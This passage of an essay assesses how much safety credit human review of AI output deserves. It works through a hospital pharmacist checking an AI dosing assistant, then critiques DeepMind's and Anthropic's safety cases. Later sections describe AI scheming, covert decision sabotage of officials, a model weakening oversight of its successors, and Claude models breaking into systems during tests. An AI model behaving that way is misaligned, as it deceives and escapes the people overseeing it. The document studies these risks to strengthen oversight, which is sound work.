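6. Keep training apart from measurement. Training sessions can include many errors and immediate feedback, as in the DiagnosUs experiment, but the hospital should then check whether false alarms have risen.
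7. Decide in advance what a bad result will trigger. The hospital might shorten the queue, add a second check, or stop using the assistant for certain drugs. A pharmacist who falls below the minimum could return to reviewing under supervision.
8. Repeat some of the tests with the automated checker switched off, and repeat the whole set when the developer changes the assistant.

The programme takes up pharmacists' time with fictitious patients. If pharmacists learn to recognise these patients, perhaps because they have no nursing notes, the programme will no longer measure how pharmacists review real ones. People who suspect a test tend to behave differently, so the measured catch rate is probably too high. If managers use the results to punish individuals, pharmacists have a good reason to warn each other about the fictitious patients.

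AI companies could adapt the method to their agents. Apollo Research has already planted failures in agents' transcripts to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag. They suggest planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, across all agent activity and counting how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. Planting them only among the flagged transcripts would measure how well the reviewers catch flaws but not how many the monitors miss.

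Seeded errors test pharmacists only on the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. The hospital should also have independent experts recheck a random sample of real doses that pharmacists approved. If 2% of recommendations are wrong and pharmacists stop 60% of those, a sample of 1,000 approved doses would contain about eight errors. Finding them would take a lot of work, but they could include a kind of mistake missing from the hospital's list.

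## Calculating the credit a human review has earned

Suppose the hospital plants 30 wrong doses and its pharmacists catch all 30. This is much better evidence than a log of approvals, though it doesn't prove they catch every wrong dose. The safety case needs to express this evidence as a number. Chemical plants and nuclear power stations have estimated human reliability for decades. Their methods need adapting for AI output, but they show how little credit engineers claim for a person, even one with an easier task than the pharmacist's.

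### Layers of protection

Many industrial sites use layer of protection analysis (LOPA). An analyst lists the events that could start an accident, estimates how often each happens, and multiplies that frequency by the chance that each safeguard fails when needed. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) explains how to do this for petrol tanks. The Process Safety Leadership Group, a joint body of British industry and regulators, wrote it in response to the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, where about 300 tonnes of petrol overflowed from a tank and the vapour ignited.

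Suppose a worker does a task once a week and makes a particular mistake 1% of the time. The mistake then happens 0.52 times a year (52 × 0.01). Suppose also that the mistake will make a tank overflow unless an operator stops the flow, and that an operator who hears the high-level alarm fails to do so one time in ten. The tank will then overflow 0.052 times a year, or about once in 19 years. Adding an automatic shut-off that fails one time in 100 reduces this to about once in 1,900 years.

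This multiplication works only if the safeguards fail independently. The group therefore counts a safeguard as a layer only if it is effective, independent of the other layers and of whatever started the problem, and open to audit. An effective layer has to detect the danger, determine what to do, and act in time. A level alarm is only part of a layer if nobody can stop the flow. When a layer includes people, the group wants continuing evidence of their performance, including something like the functional tests that engineers run on hardware. Seeding errors for the pharmacist to catch would be such a test.

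### The tenfold limit

For an ordinary alarm, the group lets analysts assume a failure probability no lower than 0.1, so they can credit the operator's response with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. The limit comes from BS EN 61511, the British edition of IEC 61511, the international standard for automated safety systems in the process industries. The limit applies to the whole layer, including the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the valve, so even an excellent operator cannot bring the figure below 0.1.

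An analyst who wants to claim more credit must show that the whole arrangement meets the standard's requirements for a safety system. As part of this, a specialist must estimate how often the operator would fail to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response or carry it out. Even then, the group supports industry guidance that rules out claiming a hundredfold or greater reduction in risk, the standard's second safety level and above, for any function that relies on an operator.

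The tenfold credit also has conditions:

- Someone is always available to respond and has enough time to stop the flow.
- The alarm has high priority and clearly indicates the hazard, even when many other alarms are sounding.
- Operators have written instructions for the correct response and practise it.
- Neither the sensor nor the equipment that stops the flow is part of what failed.

If the operator's own mistake started the problem, the most cautious approach is to give no credit for that operator's response to the alarm. An analyst may also need to assume a failure probability above 0.1 if operators are short of time. Stack and Delanoy report in *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* that teams often find it difficult to judge how much credit is appropriate. They developed a method at Dow Chemical to make these decisions more consistent.

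### Reviewers who get no alarm

The alarm makes the operator's job much easier than the pharmacist's. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* describes an alarm's purpose as notifying the operator of a malfunction or abnormal condition that requires a response. The operator therefore knows that something is probably wrong. The pharmacist usually gets no such notice, because a wrong dose arrives in the same format as a right one, so she has to detect the error herself before she can respond to it.

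Asking the reviewer to treat every dose as an alarm would not solve this. If 1% of doses are dangerously wrong, she would get 99 false alarms for every real one, and nuisance alarms are a recognised threat to operators' reliability. So a safety case should not give her tenfold credit by analogy with an alarm operator. At most, it can use tenfold as an upper limit on the credit she might earn.

The hospital could make part of her work more like responding to an alarm by installing a separate program that flags any dose above the usual maximum. Suppose the program flags 40% of the dangerous doses, and she stops 90% of those and half of the rest. She then misses 34% of all dangerous doses (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5), so she and the program together reduce the number that get through about threefold. The program also has to be independent of the assistant, because it may not flag a dangerous dose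 if both use the same wrong weight for the patient.

### Why the checker would notice

The Process Safety Leadership Group's advice about workers who check each other's tasks is closer to AI review. The group warns that checking often reduces risk less than people expect. Some operators are reluctant to check a colleague's work, and others assume an experienced colleague has done the job correctly. The person doing the task may also take less care because someone else will check it.

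The group therefore asks why the checker would notice an error that the first person missed. For example, if the first person points out the wrong valve, the checker may correctly confirm that it is closed without realising that it is the wrong one. If both people relied on the same wrong information, the group expects the checker to repeat the mistake and gives the check no credit. A pharmacist who reads only the assistant's summary of the record is in the same position.

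An analyst who wants credit for a check has to write down what the person is checking and how they could succeed where the first person failed. If the analyst is in doubt or cannot justify the claim, the group allows no credit. It also gives no significant credit to checks people make out of habit without a formal procedure, because habits can change without anyone deciding to change them.

### Putting a number on dependence

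The group describes four levels of dependence between a worker and a checker, from low to complete, but leaves the probabilities to specialists. Nuclear engineers calculate them with a standard set of formulas from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983) sets out THERP as a way to estimate how often people's errors will affect a plant's safety equipment.

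The formulas give the chance that a person fails at a task when the previous task has also failed. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) restates them. In the table, b is the share of errors that a reviewer would miss if her failures were independent of the earlier failures.

| Dependence | Share missed | If b is 10% | If b is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
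| Zero | b | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19b) ÷ 20 | 14.5% | 6% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6b) ÷ 7 | 22.9% | 15.1% |
| High | (1 + b) ÷ 2 | 55% | 50.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Each formula is a weighted average of b and 1, where 1 means certain failure. The weight on certain failure is 5% for low dependence, about 14% for moderate and 50% for high. Using the high-dependence formula is therefore equivalent to assuming that half of the errors would get past the reviewer no matter how skilled she was.

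When dependence is high, replacing a reviewer who would miss 10% of unrelated errors with one who would miss 1% lowers the share missed only from 55% to 50.5%. Keeping the same reviewer and reducing the dependence to moderate lowers that share to about 23%. A hospital might therefore gain more by giving its pharmacist information that the assistant did not select than by hiring a better pharmacist.

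Analysts choose a level of dependence by judging how closely the tasks are related, how near they are in time and place, and how similar the people are in training and status. The level can differ between kinds of error. The pharmacist may be nearly independent of the assistant when she checks its arithmetic, but completely dependent on it when she could learn of a kidney condition only from its summary.

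Applying these formulas to a model and its reviewer extends THERP, which Swain and Guttmann designed for people working in nuclear plants. Unlike most technicians who set a valve wrongly, a language model often gives its reviewer a well-written explanation of why its output is right, so dependence could be higher than an analyst used to nuclear plants would guess.

### Estimating dependence from trials

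Yang and Park also rearrange the formulas so that an analyst can estimate the level of dependence from data:

dependence = (share missed after an earlier failure − b) ÷ (1 − b)

They use this calculation for pairs of actions by student operators on a nuclear simulator, but it also works for the dermatology trial. Physicians tested by Chanda and colleagues were wrong in 29% of decisions without help. After seeing the AI's advice, they were wrong in 66% of the decisions where the AI was wrong. That gives a dependence of about 0.52 ((0.66 − 0.29) ÷ 0.71), almost exactly THERP's high level.

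The same calculation with the physicians' first answers, which they gave before seeing the AI's, comes to about 0.26. So roughly half of the dependence existed before the AI could influence them, because they and the AI tended to fail on the same questions. The rest appeared after they saw its advice.

The trial of lung pathologists gives an even higher figure, about 0.74. The pathologists misdiagnosed 17% of cases on their own, but 78% of the readings where the AI was wrong. Both estimates come from a small number of distinct cases and could easily be off by 0.15 or more. Still, they are a good reason to assume high dependence until someone has tested the reviewers in question.

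### The hospital's numbers

Suppose the assistant makes 100,000 recommendations a year, of which 1,000 (1%) are dangerously wrong, and that the pharmacist would miss 10% of errors unrelated to her own blind spots. These inputs are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on the assumed link between the assistant's errors and her blind spots.

| Assumption about the review | Dangerous errors passed each year | Risk reduction |
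|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 10-fold |
| Low dependence | 145 | 6.9-fold |
| Moderate dependence | 229 | 4.4-fold |
| High dependence | 550 | 1.8-fold |
| 34% catch rate, as in the dermatology trial | about 660 | 1.5-fold |
| Complete dependence, or no credit | 1,000 | None |

The pharmacist is equally skilled in every row that uses THERP's formulas. If the hospital assumed independence when dependence was high, it would expect 100 dangerous errors to pass, but 550 would.

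These are doses that get past the pharmacist, so the hospital still has to multiply them by h, the chance in the harm formula that such a dose hurts someone.

The developer can also use the table to work out how much the assistant must improve. If the hospital could accept 100 dangerous errors a year and dependence was high, the assistant's rate of dangerous errors would have to fall from 1% to about 0.18%. Even that rate might be too high, because reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer.

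### Adding a second reviewer

The hospital might add a second pharmacist and argue that she will miss only 10% of what the first one misses, cutting the 100 errors to 10. This argument is correct only if the first pharmacist's failures are independent of the assistant's, and the second pharmacist's are independent of the first's.

If dependence is high at both steps, each pharmacist misses 55% of the errors that reach her. About 300 of the 1,000 get through (1,000 × 0.55 × 0.55), which is 30 times as many as the hospital claimed. THERP's formulas include only the influence of the step immediately before, but the same misleading explanation could persuade both pharmacists. If every explanation that persuaded the first pharmacist also persuaded the second, the second review would stop nothing and 550 errors would remain.

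The second check would catch more errors if it used different information. For example, a nurse could weigh the patient and compare the result with the weight used to calculate the dose. If that made her check only moderately dependent on the first, about 126 errors would get through (550 × 0.229). Weighing the patient can only reveal errors that involve weight, so the hospital should apply this calculation to those errors alone and work out the rest separately.

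### How many planted errors a claim needs

The hospital can replace these assumptions with a measured miss rate by planting errors in the queue. Claiming a lower miss rate requires more planted errors. If pharmacists missed 10% of planted errors, they would have a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of catching 29 in a row, so catching all 29 supports a miss rate below 10% at 95% confidence. Supporting a miss rate below 1% would take about 299 planted errors with no misses.

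If a reviewer catches all n planted errors, the miss rate could still be as high as roughly 3 ÷ n, which is about 10% for the 30 errors at the start of this section. If the reviewer misses one, the number of planted errors needed rises from 29 to 46 for the 10% claim, and from 299 to 473 for the 1% claim.

At five planted errors a week, a test with 29 errors would take about six weeks and a test with 299 would take more than a year. The developer might well release a new version of the assistant before the longer test finished, and the hospital would then have to start again. If the hospital wanted to make the 10% claim separately for five kinds of error, it would need 145 planted errors even if its pharmacists never missed one.

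Perfect scores are unlikely, given the trial results. If pharmacists missed 40 of 100 planted errors, the hospital's best estimate of the miss rate would be 40%, but the upper limit at 95% confidence would be about 49%. A cautious hospital would use the upper limit in its safety case and assume that 490 of the 1,000 dangerous errors get through.

These calculations treat every planted error as independent evidence, but one careless pharmacist could account for most of the misses. Suppose ten pharmacists each review 30 planted errors, and the correlation between results from the same pharmacist is 0.1. The correction described for the dermatology trial divides the 300 results by 3.9, so they count as only about 77 independent results. If the pharmacists missed none of the errors, the results would support a miss rate below about 4%, rather than the uncorrected 1%.

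Confidence limits account only for chance variation. If the hospital planted only tenfold overdoses, a perfect score would be little evidence that reviewers catch subtler mistakes, no matter how many overdoses it planted.

### Subtracting the harm from wrong rejections

A review also does some harm, because pharmacists reject some of the 99,000 recommendations that were right. A patient may then get a worse dose, or get the right one too late. The credit has to be net of this:

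net benefit = 1,000 × c − 99,000 × f × w

Here c is the catch rate, f is the share of correct doses that the pharmacist wrongly changes or seriously delays, and w is the average harm from each such change or delay, as a fraction of the harm from a dangerous error. The result is the review's net benefit, expressed as an equivalent number of dangerous errors prevented.

With high dependence, the pharmacist stops 450 dangerous errors. Suppose she also wrongly rejects 2% of correct doses, or 1,980 a year, and each wrong rejection does a tenth as much harm as a dangerous error. The net benefit is then equivalent to stopping about 252 dangerous errors, a little over half of the 450.

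A second pharmacist with the same rates would stop another 248 dangerous errors and wrongly reject about 1,940 more correct doses, for a further net benefit of about 53. But if each wrong rejection did a fifth as much harm as a dangerous error, the first pharmacist would still do slightly more good than harm, but adding the second would do more harm than good.

The dermatology trial suggests that a 2% rate of wrong changes could be too low, since about 10% of the AI's right answers ended in a wrong decision. At that rate, the hospital's pharmacist would wrongly change about 10,300 correct doses a year. Her review would then be worthwhile only if a dangerous error did at least 23 times as much harm as a wrong change. The 10% rate is probably too high for her, since the physicians in the trial had to commit to their own answers first and often kept them.

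Telling pharmacists to be more suspicious would therefore also make them reject more correct doses. In the simulation by Gan and Gan, accepting false alarms on 20% of correct work instead of 5% raised the share of errors caught from 21.5% to 50.6%. With the hospital's numbers, that would stop 291 more dangerous errors and reject 14,850 more correct doses, or 51 for each extra error stopped. Whether the delay for a second look is worthwhile depends on the drug, and it may be for chemotherapy but may not be for an urgent antibiotic.

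The hospital can use the correct cases in the test queue to estimate f at the same time as the catch rate. Estimating w takes clinical judgment, and the hospital should do it before seeing the test results.

### How much to claim

The credit should depend on how directly the evidence bears on the hospital's own reviewers:

| Evidence | Credit for the review |
|---|---|
| Job titles, policies or a log of approvals | None; assume every dangerous error gets through |
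| Studies of other reviewers | None, unless the people, task and errors closely match; then the low end of the measured catch rate, until local results arrive |
| Tests of the hospital's own reviewers | The catch rate that the tests support at 95% confidence, for the kinds of error tested, with the harm from wrong rejections subtracted |

The first row follows from the rule that a system is unsafe unless shown otherwise. The fuel storage guidance is equally strict about unsupported checks. Gan and Gan similarly point out that putting reviewers in a process diagram does not show that they can recognise the relevant errors.

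In the second row, a dermatology clinic with an assistant much like the one in Chanda's trial might provisionally claim a catch rate of 23%, the low end of the wider interval calculated earlier. The hospital would still claim nothing, because none of the trials tested pharmacists checking doses. Published studies are more useful to the hospital as a warning, since the two trials above would be a defeater it had to answer if its safety case assumed that the pharmacist and the assistant fail independently.

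Even with good local tests, the hospital should claim no more than a tenfold reduction without a formal assessment of the whole review process. This limit comes from the one for alarm operators and is a judgment, because no experiment shows that ten is right for AI review. But it would be odd to trust a reviewer, whom nothing alerts to a fault, more than an operator responding to an alarm. Under this rule, a perfect score on 30 planted errors would earn the full tenfold reduction, before subtracting wrong rejections, and 40 misses out of 100 would earn about a twofold reduction.

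The credit a human review earns against a model that steers its reviewer must be based on the separate test with persuasive explanations. If the hospital has not run that test, this credit is zero. If the developer changes the assistant or the hospital changes the pharmacists' workload, all the review's credit should lapse until new tests support it.

### The objection that the numbers are falsely precise

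A critic could fairly say that this arithmetic makes guesswork look like science. Yang and Park report that THERP's weights had no documented technical basis, and that analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades even though the handbook recommended updating them. In Yang and Park's eight example pairs of actions, the estimated dependence ranged from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate came from only one or two trials in which both actions failed, so the true range could be narrower or wider. Yang and Park also assumed a value for b because they could not measure it.

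Better methods for judging the dependence between two human actions may help. Older models judge it mainly from what the actions have in common, such as the people or the location. *Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System*, by Kichline, Xing and Chang, describes a newer model from the American nuclear regulator that draws on behavioural and cognitive science. But a better model of nuclear operators would still need testing on people who review AI output.

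The critic is right that "229 dangerous errors" should never appear in a safety case as a prediction, because the formulas are not precise enough to distinguish 229 from 200 or 260. An analyst might also choose moderate dependence because it meets the target. To prevent this, the hospital could have someone outside the project choose the level, and record the reasons, before anyone calculates the result.

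A safety case that relies on a pharmacist's approval without giving a catch rate still assumes one, but readers can't see the assumption to challenge it. The hospital can avoid false precision by giving a range and checking whether its conclusion holds throughout. With the invented inputs, between 100 dangerous errors (independence) and 1,000 (complete dependence) get through. If the hospital could accept 800 and had good evidence that its pharmacists catch at least 34% of errors, it would not need to settle the level of dependence. If it could accept only 200, the argument would depend on that level, and the hospital would do better to plant errors than to refine the formula.

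## Checking published safety cases that rely on people

The human step in the hospital's safety case is easy to find because the pharmacist has a job title and a queue. It can be harder to find in the cases that AI developers publish. Google DeepMind's 2025 case for Gemini 2.5 Pro depends on people, although its headline claim does not mention them. Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 explicitly mentions people, but some of the safety benefit it attributes to them does not depend on their judgment.

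### A premise about people in an argument about a model

Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind set out their case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It concerns scheming, meaning that a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, and it covers use of the model inside the company. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Ordinary oversight of employees has been enough to stop all but the most skilled from sabotaging the company.
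2. A misaligned AI under comparable oversight would therefore need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. It would also need basic situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances that it can use to reach its goals.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on tests of stealth and of situational awareness, so it lacks at least one of them.
4. It therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

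DeepMind calls this an inability argument because the model is supposed to be safe because it lacks a skill. But the first step is about people, and it determines what counts as passing the tests in the third step. If ordinary oversight stops only clumsy saboteurs, a model needs far less stealth than the best humans have to get past it. Showing that the model is less stealthy than the best humans then does little to show that it is safe.

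In their external review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues spotted the problem on first reading. They noted that the discussion of human oversight made the case look like an argument about control, not inability. They also believed DeepMind had deliberately worded its main claim broadly, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

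DeepMind was open about the weaknesses of the comparison with employees. Its researchers listed these doubts themselves:

- A model might have a superhuman skill, for example in coding, that lets it do harm without alerting anyone.
- It might act too fast for people to intervene.
- It might have more opportunities to cause harm than an employee, and so need less stealth.
- Oversight of AI might be weaker than oversight of people, especially if reviewers face large volumes of AI-written code.
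- Developers might save money by overseeing AI less closely.

The doubt about opportunities matters even if people check AI as well as they check each other. Suppose a company's controls let through one disastrous change in every ten million. If employees make a million changes a year, a disaster gets through about once a decade. If AI agents raise the total to 20 million, one gets through about twice a year, even though the controls are as good as before.

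DeepMind expected its case to hold for the near future despite these doubts, and limited it to immediate successors of the model within four months. It did not estimate how much risk the doubts left or explain why that risk was acceptable. The reviewers still praised the case as unusually explicit for the field. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro or had meant it as exploratory research, in which case the gaps would be much easier to excuse.

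### Whether the counterexamples reach the claim

The review took six people about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind beyond a clarification of the headline claim at the start and comments on a draft near the end.

They looked for cases in which people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm. Besides Knight Capital's trading losses, they chose the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when the security company sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. One estimate put the cost in Britain alone at $2 billion or more.

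Whether CrowdStrike and Knight Capital count as counterexamples depends on what "severe" means, which DeepMind's case does not define. Elsewhere the company has described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", which probably excludes both. The reviewers set their own threshold at more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. CrowdStrike exceeds that threshold, but Knight Capital lost only about $460 million, so it isn't a counterexample by the reviewers' own definition.

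Neither company had a saboteur. DeepMind's diagram of the argument gives the premise as "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm", with no mention of intent. By the reviewers' threshold, the CrowdStrike case refutes that premise, but not the narrower claim that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people who are trying to do damage and hide it.

The reviewers mention a better example for that purpose, Société Générale, only in an appendix and without details. The French bank lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after its trader Jérôme Kerviel concealed enormous unauthorised bets. He acted deliberately, he deceived his supervisors, and the loss was well over $1 billion. DeepMind could reply that Kerviel was exceptionally good at hiding things, or that he wanted profits rather than a catastrophe. The reviewers assert that the case did not involve the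 most skilled kind of covert behaviour, but they don't examine how good his concealment was. Examining it would have helped their argument more than the Knight Capital example did.

So the counterexamples disprove the premise as DeepMind worded it, but only weaken the version its argument depends on. That still matters, because the burden of proof is on DeepMind to show that oversight works.

### The reviewers' case against relying on oversight

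The reviewers also wrote a counter-case, a structured argument that a safety case has not established its conclusion. They gave five reasons why DeepMind had not justified its reliance on people, but did not predict that Gemini would cause severe harm.

DeepMind did not specify who reviews the model's work, what they can block, how quickly they can step in or how they would shut the model down. Even the phrase "internal deployment" could mean DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. DeepMind also asserted that human oversight works but did not demonstrate it, and the historical examples are relevant to that claim.

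The next two reasons expand on doubts that DeepMind had raised. First, AI works faster and at a larger scale than employees, and many copies of one model can fail in the same way at once. Second, oversight is likely to be weaker than the safety case assumes. Review capacity will not grow as fast as AI output, and staff who trust an AI tend to check it less and give it wider permissions.

The last reason is that people who oversee a model fail in predictable ways, through automation bias, fatigue from too many alerts, time pressure and persuasion by the model. The reviewers add that the arrangement may not stay stable, because a misaligned model that helps write the software that monitors AI could weaken the oversight of its successors.

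Most of this is reasoning, not measurement, because the reviewers had no access to DeepMind's actual oversight. The exception is DeepMind's own test of "decision sabotage", in which models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. The reviewers consider it a poor test of stealth, because the results could also reflect persuasiveness or the time pressure on the people deciding. That is a fair objection to using the test to measure stealth, but it matters much less for judging whether oversight works, since people who review AI output in practice are also short of time and open to persuasion. DeepMind included the test as evidence about the model, but it may be better evidence against the premise about people.

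### Anthropic's rating of human safeguards

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes eight ways in which a misaligned Claude Opus 4.6 could create the conditions for a later catastrophe. One is "decision sabotage" within major governments, where the model shapes the information and ideas that reach important officials in order to serve its own interests. Anthropic believes that governments account for most of the remaining risk once AI developers' own use is set aside. It gives three reasons for thinking that the risk is low:

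| Reason | Anthropic's rating | What it depends on | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has no tendency to do this | Strong | Tests that found no consistent dangerous goals | A new model, or proof that the tests miss such goals |
| Governments make limited use of it | Moderate | Officials' caution, and AI's reputation for being unreliable | Wider use |
| Operators would notice | Weak | Visible reasoning, and clumsy or inexplicable recommendations | A more skilful model, or less attentive operators |

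Only the last reason relies on human judgment. The moderate reason also involves people, but it depends on officials rarely using the model, not on their catching its errors. In the harm formula, limited use lowers N, the number of outputs, and leaves the catch rate unchanged. Anthropic is therefore more cautious about human review than DeepMind was, and its argument would still hold even if officials never noticed anything, provided the model has no such tendency.

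Official caution is the reason most likely to stop holding as use grows. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that individual government employees and contractors are using AI to automate work that once took teams of analysts. The source is Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence. His examples concern surveillance, not advice to ministers, and they don't show how common the practice is. But they give reason to doubt that slow-moving institutions will keep use low, because one employee can adopt AI long before a ministry decides to.

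AI's poor reputation will not last if models keep improving. As officials come to trust the models, they are likely to use them more and question them less, so the moderate and weak reasons would lose force together. A reviewer who treated the two reasons as independent would overestimate the protection they provide.

Anthropic has a reasonable argument for giving detection some weight. It thinks a model would have to steer many interactions to influence key decisions, and that a handful of clear detections could lead the company to restrict or withdraw the model. If operators notice only 1% of attempts, they have a 95% chance of noticing at least one of 300 attempts (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

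Someone who notices an attempt then has to tell Anthropic, which has no monitoring aimed at sabotage by models that outside customers use, beyond ordinary channels for voluntary reports. Even for its own staff, Anthropic put "only modest effort" into checking how reliably people report bad behaviour. If one in ten noticed attempts led to a report, Anthropic's chance of hearing about at least one would fall to 26%. It would fall further if the same officials tended to miss every attempt for the same reason, which is likely when the advice is persuasive.

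A single well-timed recommendation might also be enough to cause harm. In an earlier pilot report, Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that its evidence was less reassuring about harm from one-off actions than about harm that needs long, reliable execution. Governments make some decisions quickly and only once, such as whether to respond to an apparent attack.

### What METR examined

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed a separate but, according to Anthropic, nearly identical edition of the sabotage analysis. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. METR's staff saw the unredacted text and asked more than two dozen follow-up questions, so they had much better access than DeepMind's reviewers.

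METR "mostly" agreed with Anthropic on government decisions but found a significant issue with the reasoning. The "strong" rating depends on Anthropic's alignment assessment, which tests for dangerous goals, and METR judged those tests not sensitive enough. Opus 4.6 might recognise that a test scenario is artificial and behave better than it otherwise would. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught.

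METR's review neither disputes nor tests the two reasons that depend on people, which are officials' caution and operators' attention. Leaving them aside was sensible given limited time, because Anthropic relied mostly on the model's tendencies. But if that reason is weaker than Anthropic thought, the argument depends more on the two about people.

METR also drew some confidence from the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is decent evidence against dramatic failures, but it does little to rule out quiet influence on officials, because nobody would record that as an incident.

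Another of METR's criticisms shows how expert opinion can mislead even when it comes from the right people. Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff and reported that none believed the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had first said this was likely and two had said it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after a follow-up. The follow-up may have cleared up a misunderstanding, but METR worried that it had pressured them. Anthropic disclosed the original answers in the model's system card but gave only the final result in its risk report, which METR thought somewhat overstated the agreement.

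Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it only required a change to the wording of one minor point. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto. A published review is weaker evidence when the developer could have blocked it, because readers would not see any reviews the developer blocked.

### What had changed by August

In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low rather than very low", and refers to its August 2026 risk report for the reason. The company had become less certain after several incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had made a smaller change in April, when it rated the risk for Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos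 Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The incidents show that the audits can miss serious misbehaviour, as METR had suspected in the spring, so a rating of "strong" based on those audits now looks too generous. The incidents don't show that any Claude model would try to mislead officials.

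Anthropic's tests also provide evidence about how well people notice problems. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that models had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions in these tests. Staff found out only through a large retrospective review, which they began after similar trouble at OpenAI. If specialists at the developer overlooked that, a government office is unlikely to notice that a briefing is slightly slanted.

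The August report still listed government decisions among eight routes to harm, and still argued that outside organisations use the models less, and more conservatively, than Anthropic does. Anthropic's own use of human reviewers seems to have changed faster. In February, it listed mandatory manual review of code among its safeguards, with an additional check by Claude that could not block anything. The August report describes code review by Claude Opus 4.8, and Mowshowitz infers that people no longer do most of the reviewing. If he is right, that safeguard lapsed within about six months. He also notes that the trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August report.

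### Questions for a reviewer

Reviewers don't need four person-months to find most of these faults. Many of the doubts that DeepMind's reviewers developed over three months were already in the notes from their first individual readings. Each question below would have exposed a fault in one of the two cases:

| Question | The fault behind it |
|---|---|
| If the people approved everything, which claims would fail? | A premise about human oversight set the pass mark for DeepMind's tests of the model |
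| Who are these people, what can they block, and how quickly? | DeepMind relied on "default oversight" without giving roles, powers or response times |
| Which harms count? | DeepMind left "severe harm" undefined, so nobody could settle which disasters were counterexamples |
| What results do these people get on this kind of output? | DeepMind cited "threat modelling and examples" but supplied no formal threat model or worked example |
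| How much risk does each unanswered doubt leave? | DeepMind listed its doubts about oversight without estimating their size |
| Does the credit depend on people's judgment or on how little they use the model? | Anthropic's moderate rating rewards governments' slow adoption |
| What measurable change would end the credit? | Government use may be growing, and people may have stopped reviewing most of Anthropic's code |
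| If someone notices a problem, who will hear about it? | Anthropic depends on voluntary reports from outside users |
| Could one trend weaken several safeguards at once? | Growing trust would increase officials' use of the model and reduce their scrutiny |
| Did anyone change their answer after the developer asked again? | Five of Anthropic's 16 survey participants did |
| Who outside the company tested the human step, and could the developer suppress the result? | METR's review contains no such test for governments, and Anthropic held a veto |

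The question about approving everything should come first, because the others are useful only once the reviewer has found the human step. In DeepMind's case, the argument for demanding top human-level stealth fails this test, while Anthropic's government argument loses only its weakest reason.

### Rewriting "humans review outputs"

A developer or hospital that can answer these questions can also write a better claim. The hospital might have started with this one:

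> A pharmacist reviews every recommendation, so harmful recommendations do not reach patients.

Nobody could test that sentence, because it gives no rate and no conditions. A testable version covers one kind of error and could read as follows, with invented figures:

> On the six adult wards that use version 4 of the assistant, pharmacists stop at least 48% of dangerous recommendations that overlook kidney disease noted in the patient's record. They see the full record, check no more than 20 recommendations an hour, and can reject any of them without permission. Over five months, the hospital planted 100 such errors, and ten pharmacists caught 60 of them. The hospital does not claim that pharmacists stop recommendations designed to persuade them. The 48% claim lapses after a year, or sooner if the developer changes the model or the workload exceeds the hourly limit.

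The hospital claims 48% rather than 60% because it uses the lower limit at 95% confidence. Each pharmacist saw ten planted errors, so if the correlation between results from the same pharmacist is 0.1, the 100 results count as about 53 independent ones. If the assistant makes 200 of these errors a year, the hospital has to plan for up to 104 getting past the pharmacists. It may decide that this is too many and add an automatic check of kidney function, which the original sentence gave it no reason to do.

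Later results can also count against the new claim. If the true catch rate were 48% and the results were independent, pharmacists would have about a 1.4% chance of catching eight or fewer of the next 30 planted errors. If that happened, the hospital would have to withdraw the claim or explain what had changed.

Anthropic could treat government caution in the same way. It could replace "Governments are generally conservative" with a claim that no major government uses Claude to prepare more than a stated share of the briefings that reach its ministers, based on a quarterly survey of government customers. The company would have to choose the share and defend it. Some governments would refuse to answer, and Anthropic could not then count their use as low because it could not confirm it.
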